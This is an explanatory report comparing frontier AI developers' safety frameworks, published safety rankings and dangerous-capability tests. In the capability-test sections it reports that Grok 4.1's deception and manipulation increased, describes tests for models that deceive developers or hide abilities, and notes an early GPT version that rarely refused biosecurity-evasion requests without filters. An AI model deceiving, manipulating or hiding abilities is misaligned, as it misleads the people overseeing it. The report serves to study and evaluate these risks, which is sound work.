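# How safety practices vary among frontier AI developers, and what the public understands of AI risk

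## What are frontier AI developers expected to do about safety?

Frontier AI developers train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, governments, researchers and the companies themselves have developed a loose set of expectations for models that could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or that could escape their developers' control. Developers are expected to test for these dangers, protect against them, let outsiders check, and publish what they did. These expectations began as voluntary promises, and California and the European Union, among others, have since written some of them into law. Companies vary widely in how fully they meet these expectations, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which decide what to publish.

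### Which companies count

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade developers on safety for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, which serve as a convenient working list of frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

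The institute started from the April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. It then considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. These criteria are debatable. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies, but it stayed on the list because of its sustained investment. The regional rule guarantees a European company a place regardless of how capable its models are.

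Others define the group differently. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts nine leading developers in China alone, adding ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun to the institute's three, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", as recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Only a handful of companies could meet a strict reading of that standard at any one time, yet the signatories include IBM and Samsung, whose models nobody ranks near the top. So the claim that "most frontier developers have a safety policy" can be true or false depending on whose list is used.

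### From training to release

Developers typically plan to run safety tests during a model's training, which takes weeks or months, and again before and after its release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies. METR is a research organisation that also tests models itself.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could lead to severe harm. Testers might ask Heron to find the fault in a laboratory protocol for growing a virus, break into a mock company network, or carry out AI research without help. METR found that the dangers named most often in company policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can manipulate people on a large scale, whether it can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, or whether it tends to deceive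 its developers.

If Heron fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. A model that fails on a single unaided attempt can succeed with a search tool, a better prompt, more computing time or a hundred more attempts, and a determined attacker would use all of these. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Weak elicitation produces low scores that look reassuring, so two companies can report the same result on the same test when only one has good evidence that its model lacks the ability.

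A model may score highly on exam questions about pathogens without being of practical help to someone working in a laboratory. To measure practical help, developers run uplift trials, in which they give one group of people the model and another group only the ordinary internet, set both the same task, and compare how far each group gets. According to METR, Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials with novices, tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions.

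The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability it has set in advance at which stronger protection becomes necessary. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, set one threshold at the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Words like "significant" leave room for judgement. OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about its deep research tool, and concluded that, before the company added protections, the tool was close to the threshold of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached it.

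If Heron reaches the threshold, the company needs safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, or limit who gets access. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run Heron without the filter.

At about this point, the company may have external testers try the model before its public release. They may come from a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or from a private organisation such as METR, which has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Auditors, by contrast, check whether the developer did what it said it would and whether its evidence supports its conclusions, which they can do without testing the model.

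The company's staff may already have been using Heron for weeks to write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it is easy to overlook because there is no launch. A model that misbehaves can do damage inside the company before anyone outside knows it exists. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before it opens a model to broad internal use.

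When the company releases Heron, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The form of the release matters as much as the card. If people can reach Heron only through the company's website or paid connection, the company can adjust the filters, ban a user or withdraw the model. If it releases Heron as an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, modify them and run them privately, and the company cannot take them back. The download also does not include the filters that run on the company's servers. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek has for this reason undertaken to test, without such filters, every model it plans to release openly.

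After releasing a model, the company monitors it for misuse and closes the accounts involved. A candid company also publishes what it finds. OpenAI has regularly issued such reports since February 2024, and in November 2025 Anthropic described a cyber-espionage campaign that had used its models.

### The logic of a safety framework

A safety framework is the standing policy that ties these steps together. Its core is a promise that if Heron can guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen, the company will not release it until safeguards reliably prevent users from getting that help. If no safeguard works well enough, Heron stays unreleased, and in the extreme case the company stops developing it. A promise to stop development is called a pause commitment.

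The example involves separate judgements about what the model can do without safeguards and how much risk remains once they are in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, treats these as two thresholds that a model meets in sequence. This approach appeals to companies because they do not have to build expensive protection against a danger that has yet to appear. It also appeals to everyone else, because a company names its conditions before it has a finished product it would like to sell.

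How to set the trigger is less settled. A company can measure risk against a fixed point in the past, or it can measure only how much its model adds to what other models already make possible. DeepSeek chose a version of the relative approach in its policy of 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies in each of four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model falls in the lowest tier, and DeepSeek may release its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model falls in the middle tier, and one that matches the best closed models falls in the top tier. In both cases, a new ethics committee has to approve the release of the weights.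 A model that needs the committee's approval this year might not need it next year, even if it is just as dangerous, because a competitor has released a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". Its report also gives the case against a fixed baseline, which could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

### Where the expectations came from

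In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test the security of their systems before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). They also agreed to publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Publishing a system card is one way to meet this reporting commitment.

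None of this specified what a company should do if a test went badly. METR had been promoting the if-then idea that year, and in September 2023 Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed within months with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Companies have kept revising these documents, so a claim about "Anthropic's policy" is unclear without a version number. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, from 1.0 to 3.4, four of them dated February to May 2026.

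The Seoul summit of May 2024 turned a practice of a few companies into an international expectation. Sixteen companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They would be open about how they did this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before that summit.

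Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, as the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows.

| Status in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | MiniMax, 01.AI |

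The twelve texts vary a good deal, and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them. Later, in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported which of the nine developers in its own index had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had done both. Mistral and Z.ai had signed but still had not published a framework, well over a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed, although DeepSeek's December policy means it has now published more than Mistral and Z.ai. Chinese developers also work under state guidance, most recently the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

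### Promise, disclosure and practice

A comparison between developers can measure what each company promises, discloses or does. Promises are in frameworks and public commitments, which anyone can read. Disclosure is what a company publishes about a particular model, mostly in the system card. Practice is what the staff did, including which tests they ran, how rigorously they ran them and whether a bad result delayed a launch. Outsiders see only parts of this practice, through external testers, journalists, whistleblowers and incidents that become public.

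The three often do not match. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Z.ai, by contrast, has no published framework, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with some protection against threats from internal deployment.

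SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by the nine Chinese developers on its list. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had such a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. This is a damning record on disclosure, even though a great many of the models must have been nowhere near the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about the companies' safety practices because, as China Economic Review notes, they may have tested in private.

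A company's statement also doesn't prove what happened inside it. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Liu reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January for similar reasons. If these accounts are accurate, the delays were costly and are real evidence of practice, but outsiders cannot easily check how long a pause lasted or what prompted it. The Future of Life Institute faces the same problem across the companies it assesses. It lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented based on Anthropic's own survey answer, and it acknowledges that it has to take official reports as truthful and often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one. Every other safeguard depends on protecting model weights from theft, but the institute could not assess how well each company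 does this because companies publish so little about it.

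## How far apart are the developers in published rankings?

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, three companies scored well above the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic received 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta followed at 1.32, and the other five scored below 1, with Mistral lowest at 0.33. Rankings of disclosure give a different order. xAI failed the safety index, yet seven months earlier another study had placed it among the companies with the most complete documentation. Both results can be right because the index and the study measure different things.

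### How the institute grades

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship model and any checks by outsiders. Current harms includes privacy, watermarking, military work, the company's record of incidents and scores on public safety benchmarks. The safety frameworks domain covers written policies, and existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. Information sharing is the broadest domain, ranging from whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot to how it lobbies on AI safety laws.

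Most of the evidence comes from public system cards, research papers, policies, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters they seldom disclose, such as internal deployment and whistleblower protection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies on this evidence. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, and they give each company one letter per domain rather than a mark for each indicator. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, so a missing uplift trial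 might determine one reviewer's grade and barely affect another's. The standard is absolute, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A.

The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. The table gives the results, with the number of indicators in each domain in brackets.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
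|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 (D) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
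| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 (D) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 (D) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | – | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The largest gap between developers ranked next to each other is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. DeepSeek received its F for safety frameworks before it published its policy in December 2026.

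### From domain grades to an overall score

On the institute's scale, a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's six letter grades add up to 2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3 = 15.3, for an average of 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published 2.66.

The gap arises because the Future of Life Institute computes the overall score from unrounded domain averages but rounds those averages down when it converts them to letters. Its December 2025 edition shows both the averages and the letters. Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment appeared as a C+, though it was only 0.02 short of a B-. Anthropic's six domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74. They average 2.67, which matches the published overall score, while averaging the corresponding letter grades would have given 2.50.

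The July report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Under the same rule, the C is correct, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The C+ may be left over from December, when OpenAI scored 2.31, so the apparent drop of a grade reflects a fall of only 0.03 points. Rounding can also reverse the order of two companies. Averaging the July letter grades would put Alibaba Cloud (0.68) ahead of Z.ai (0.57).

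The choice of domains makes a bigger difference. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, but each domain makes up a sixth of the total. If reviewers treated all indicators within a domain alike, one existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. Every company also does badly on existential safety. Without it, the average of Anthropic's letter grades rises from 2.55 to 2.80. If the institute rounded in July as it had in December, the unrounded average would be between 2.85 and 2.94, and Anthropic would have a B-.

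The order at the top is more stable than the grades. Removing any single domain leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the first four places. The order further down changes more easily. Without the current harms domain, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and might pass both.

### What changed after December

The December edition covered eight companies, not including Mistral, and used 35 indicators and eight reviewers. It drew on evidence up to 8 November 2025 about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. By July, only Meta's score had risen, by 0.22. DeepSeek had lost 0.55, xAI 0.52 and Z.ai 0.24, while the top three had each moved by 0.07 or less. Anthropic's total was steady, but its grade fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and from A- to B+ in information sharing, and it gained a little in the other four domains.

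Some of these changes reflect what companies did, such as Meta publishing a fuller safety framework. But the assessment also changed. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Meta answered the survey after skipping it in December. xAI had no public whistleblowing policy in December but described its internal rules in the survey. In July it sent no answers, and its governance grade fell from D to F, though the rules may not have changed.

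### Measures of disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measures only how much companies disclose about a flagship model. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers independently scored 13 companies on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They settled the other 138 by discussion, then gave the companies a chance to respond.

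The average score was about 41. IBM led with 95, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, which tops the safety index, was in a middle group with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba. That group averaged 36. Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 points for what went into the model. Mistral was in the bottom group. These results cover the flagship models of May 2025, among them Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3.

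Many of the indicators have little to do with severe risk. A company earns as many points for disclosing its water use or organisation chart as for evaluating its model's risks before release and publishing the results. IBM scored 95 without having published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. A company can also earn a point for admitting that it lacks a piece of information, if it names the supplier that holds it.

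Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. When companies then responded to their initial scores, the average rose by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The fall in the average from 58 in 2024 also calls for caution, because Wan and colleagues had kept only nine of the 100 earlier indicators unchanged and made several stricter, and half as many companies submitted reports. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

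*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses software to score the documentation of 50 models. The software searches the web for each model's documentation on a list of topics. Three language models then label the coverage of each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Evaluating all 50 models cost less than $3. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score and critical risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, another 20%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers below 60%.

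| Measure | Evidence covered | Who scores | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | Claude 4 and Grok 3, the flagships of May 2025 | Two researchers per indicator | Middle group, averaging 36 of 100 | 14 of 100, joint last |
| Transparency atlas | Public documentation of 50 models, to December 2025 | Three language models | About 80% | About 80% |
| Safety index | Company practices, to 3 June 2026 | Seven experts | 2.66, first of nine | 0.65, seventh of nine |

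xAI's leap from 14 to about 80 between two studies of disclosure, both from December 2025, has several likely causes. Wan and colleagues examined Grok 3. By the time of the atlas, xAI had published a model card for Grok 4.1 that concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, which are the kinds of topic that carry most weight in the atlas. Training data, where companies disclose least, makes up only 15% of the atlas score.

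The atlas's method is also less reliable. The atlas counts 23 scored subsections, but its scoring table lists 36, and it reports no comparison of the language models' labels with those of human readers. Wan and colleagues did make such a comparison when they used an AI agent to help search for documents. For the average company, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to weed out.

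The gap between the atlas and the safety index is easier to explain, because the atlas scores how fully a developer describes its model and the index scores how well it manages the risks. A developer earns full credit in the atlas for a detailed account of how often its model deceives people, even if the model does so frequently. The safety index's reviewers asked what xAI had tested, what would follow from a bad result and what harm its products had done. They found no data on automated AI research, no procedure linking its capability thresholds to release decisions, and a poor record of harm.

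### Objections and replies

All three measures rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they tend to reward companies for producing documents. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers could write more about the heavily weighted topics simply to raise their scores. This is less of a problem for the safety index, which also draws on outside benchmarks, news reports and the survey. The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, but its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. There was almost no information on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. Companies can also be criticised for what they disclose. OpenAI was the only company to disclose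 how its external tests relate to internal deployment, and the institute then criticised it for completing those tests only after broad internal use had begun.

Because reviewers are free to weigh the evidence, they can consider whether xAI's safety framework constrains anything, whereas a checklist would give xAI credit just for having one. But outsiders cannot see how the reviewers reached their judgements. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how far reviewers disagreed. It acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that letting them choose their own weights can make grades less consistent. Small gaps between developers and small changes between editions therefore carry little information, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for one outlying reviewer to have caused.

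The institute itself campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement. A company trying to build superintelligence could hardly sign that statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

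In its defence, the Future of Life Institute says that its staff collect the evidence and outside experts, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, do the grading. It publishes the evidence it gave them and invites corrections on its website. It says it includes the existential safety domain, which has no explicit counterpart in the main governance frameworks, because planning for such risks has become urgent. These are reasonable safeguards, but the institute still picks the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. Its outlook probably affects how harsh the grades are more than who comes first, since Anthropic leads with or without existential safety. It may affect the lower places, because companies gain credit when their leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk, and Mistral's leaders play that risk down.

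Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose business users can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint has some force for one indicator, which covers whether a provider stops customers from removing safeguards through further training. That is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F. Not all of Mistral's models are open, either. Wan and colleagues list its flagship of May 2025, Mistral Medium 3, as available only through the company's own paid API.

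Comparing Chinese with American companies is harder still. American developers often make voluntary promises, while Chinese developers work under binding rules, official standards and drafts that indicate what regulators will want next. The institute says it is unclear which of these a company is more likely to follow. It suggests that Chinese firms may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators have different expectations. To reduce bias, it gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, but how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law remains unsettled. In December reviewers praised Chinese companies for the watermarking their government requires. In July the institute said the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". A developer's reason for taking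 a precaution may not matter to someone who only wants to know how safe a model is, but it does matter for predicting what the company would do if the rules changed.

In interviews for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, both warned against reading the table as a contest between countries, or between closed and open models. xAI, an American company with closed models, scored close to DeepSeek, a Chinese company with open ones. Tegmark said the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been at it the longest, and he declined to guess which. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

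## How do developers' tests for dangerous capabilities differ?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published substantial results from dangerous-capability evaluations of the flagship models they offered in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the other four companies in the AI Safety Index, published almost none. The published results do not show whose model is the most dangerous, because each company ran its own tests, chose how much effort to put into eliciting capabilities and judged the results against its own thresholds.

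### Who reported a test

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the system cards and related reports for one flagship model per company, up to 3 June 2026. The table summarizes its findings. Misalignment tests check whether a model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or works against its instructions.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
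|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | None |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Reported | Reported | None | Reported | Partly, under misalignment |
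| DeepSeek V4 | None | None | None | None | None |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | Benchmark score only | None | None | None |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba Cloud) | None | None | None | None | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None | None | None |

Some of these entries are borderline. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could trick people into giving away access, but counted this as a cyber risk and reported nothing on manipulation at scale. xAI measured deception and flattery together, and both deception and manipulation had increased in Grok 4.1. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real open-source software, but presented the score as a sign of the model's quality and drew no conclusion about risk.

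Developers also report very different tests for the same capability. To see whether GPT-5.5 could automate AI research, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments and 20 problems that had each delayed the team by at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of the seven research tasks in a public set, leaving out two that needed internet access. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not base its decision on them. It asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its models' improvement, and the official in charge of its safety framework judged whether Opus 4.7 could replace the company's researchers.

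The two manipulation tests have even less in common. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants, in which the odds of someone changing a belief were up to 3.6 times higher with Gemini than with a non-AI comparison. If 20% of people changed their minds without the model, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so with it. The company judged this below its alert threshold, and the figure was no higher than for the previous model. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 run two simulated influence campaigns, one to discourage voting and one to deepen political division. It concluded that people would still have to direct most of the steps. Google DeepMind's test measured persuasiveness in conversation, while Anthropic's measured the ability to run an operation, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

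### Biology in detail

Tests for biological and chemical capabilities are the most fully documented. The table shows the size of each developer's tests, the comparison used and the conclusion, as reported by the Future of Life Institute.

| Model | Questions or experts | Compared with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 biology and 2 chemistry experts, plus automated tests | Expert scores and other Claude models | May be able to help make known weapons, so needs strong safeguards; cannot yet help make novel ones |
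| GPT-5.5 | 350 virology questions, 108 on laboratory protocols, 156 on troubleshooting, plus design tasks | 19 PhD-level scientists on one test, 12 on another | "High" capability, below "Critical" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No number given | What people can find on the web | Below the alert threshold |
| Muse Spark | No number given | Other models | "High risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after |
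| Grok 4.1 | No number given | Human baselines and other models | No risk tier; similar to Grok 4 |

OpenAI relied most heavily on question sets. The 350 virology questions came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had kept them private so that models could not learn the answers in training. For the troubleshooting test, experts wrote out 52 laboratory procedures, and OpenAI asked three questions about each. Twelve PhD-level scientists took the test to provide a human baseline, and the scientist at the 80th percentile got 36.4% right. A model that scored 40% would therefore outscore most of the scientists even though it got most of the questions wrong, so its score would be hard to interpret without the baseline. The baseline depends heavily on a few people, since only two or three of the twelve scored above 36.4%.

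GPT-5.5 beat the human baseline on some of the knowledge tests. OpenAI also gave the model practical design problems, such as identifying which of several proteins would bind to a target, because it considered these closer to the skills that would make a model "Critical". The model scored below OpenAI's preset thresholds on the most relevant of these problems.

Anthropic relied more on expert judgement. Eleven experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with Opus 4.7 and scored how much it helped and whether the resulting plans were feasible. They found it good at pulling together published research, but weak when a problem needed a new approach and overconfident about whether particular steps would work. It also needed a lot of guidance. Anthropic added long virology tasks in which the model could use specialist software, and worked with the company Dyno Therapeutics to test how well it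 could design biological sequences. Opus 4.7 did worse on the sequence design test than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model.

Google DeepMind combined public question sets with open-ended questions tailored to attackers with different skills and resources. A panel of experts then judged the evidence as a whole. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and usable information, but that the information was not novel or complete enough at critical stages to significantly help attackers with low or medium resources. Much of the published detail comes from a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, which the newer model's card refers readers to.

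Meta tested laboratory knowledge, the ability to find mistakes in experiments, and computational biology with software tools. It ran its most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools and described those results as a lower bound on what the model could do. xAI tested similar skills in five areas, including reading scientific papers and spotting errors in laboratory protocols. It left out the questions with images from two of its question sets, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of companies that used the full sets.

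### Why the conclusions do not line up

Developers define their thresholds differently, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is not necessarily safer than GPT-5.5, even though it was below its company's threshold and GPT-5.5 had reached "High". Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is the ability to meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is the ability to stand in for the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. Google DeepMind asks whether the model would significantly help a poorly or moderately resourced attacker, and Meta asks whether it would contribute substantially to one of several predefined scenarios.

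The companies also handle uncertainty differently. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had reached CB-1, so it applied the stronger protections. Meta likewise acted because it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute to serious harm. Google DeepMind concluded that its model had not reached the threshold. Given the same ambiguous evidence, a company that acts when it cannot rule out danger will announce a more alarming result than one that waits for signs of danger. A more alarming announcement is therefore a poor reason to think a model is more dangerous.

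Developers' risk labels are also hard to compare because they treat safeguards differently. OpenAI's "High" label for GPT-5.5 describes what the model can do, regardless of how good its filters are. Meta's labels describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so Muse Spark went from "high" to "moderate or lower" even though its knowledge of biology hadn't changed. xAI tested Grok 4.1 but assigned it no tier, so readers have to interpret its scores themselves.

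A more recent example shows how much a test's setup can affect its result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship, all built on the same underlying model. In a test of whether it would help people evade biosecurity screening, the model refused every request with all safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the external filters off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every time even without the filters. The result with all safeguards on would not have shown that the early version depended almost entirely on its filters for this task.

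Developers also differ in whether they release the same version of a model that they tested. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai released the version that went through their final safety tests. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of tests, though it described the changes.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each of 100 hacking problems every time it tries. With one attempt per problem, it will score about 20%. If the testers allow ten attempts and count a problem as solved when any of them works, the model fails a problem only if it fails ten times in a row. The chance of that is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the same model would score about 89%.

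More attempts do not always raise a model's score. A model that always solves the same 20 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 80 will score 20% however many attempts it gets. A single-attempt score of 20% is therefore compatible with a ten-attempt score anywhere from 20% to 89%, and converting one into the other requires the results for individual problems.

Developers' scoring rules differ in how many attempts they allow a model. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 on one set of cyber problems by its chance of success in twelve attempts, which it estimated from sixteen runs. By the usual method, a problem that the model solved in only one of the sixteen runs would add 0.75 of a point, because a random choice of twelve runs has a 75% chance of including the successful one. The same problem would add only 0.06 if scored on single attempts, which is how OpenAI scored another cyber test. Meta reported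 results on Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, for numbers of attempts ranging from one to thirty.

Even the Future of Life Institute seems to have lost track of how many attempts a score allows. It gives Opus 4.7 a score of 96% on Cybench, but calls this a single-attempt score in one place and success within ten attempts in another. If the score is for a single attempt, the model succeeds on 96% of its attempts, but if it allows ten, the model might succeed on as few as 28%.

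The right number of attempts in a test depends on the danger. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, so giving a model ten attempts is realistic. Someone given ten different laboratory procedures might need weeks to find out which one is right. A high score from repeated attempts is therefore more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology.

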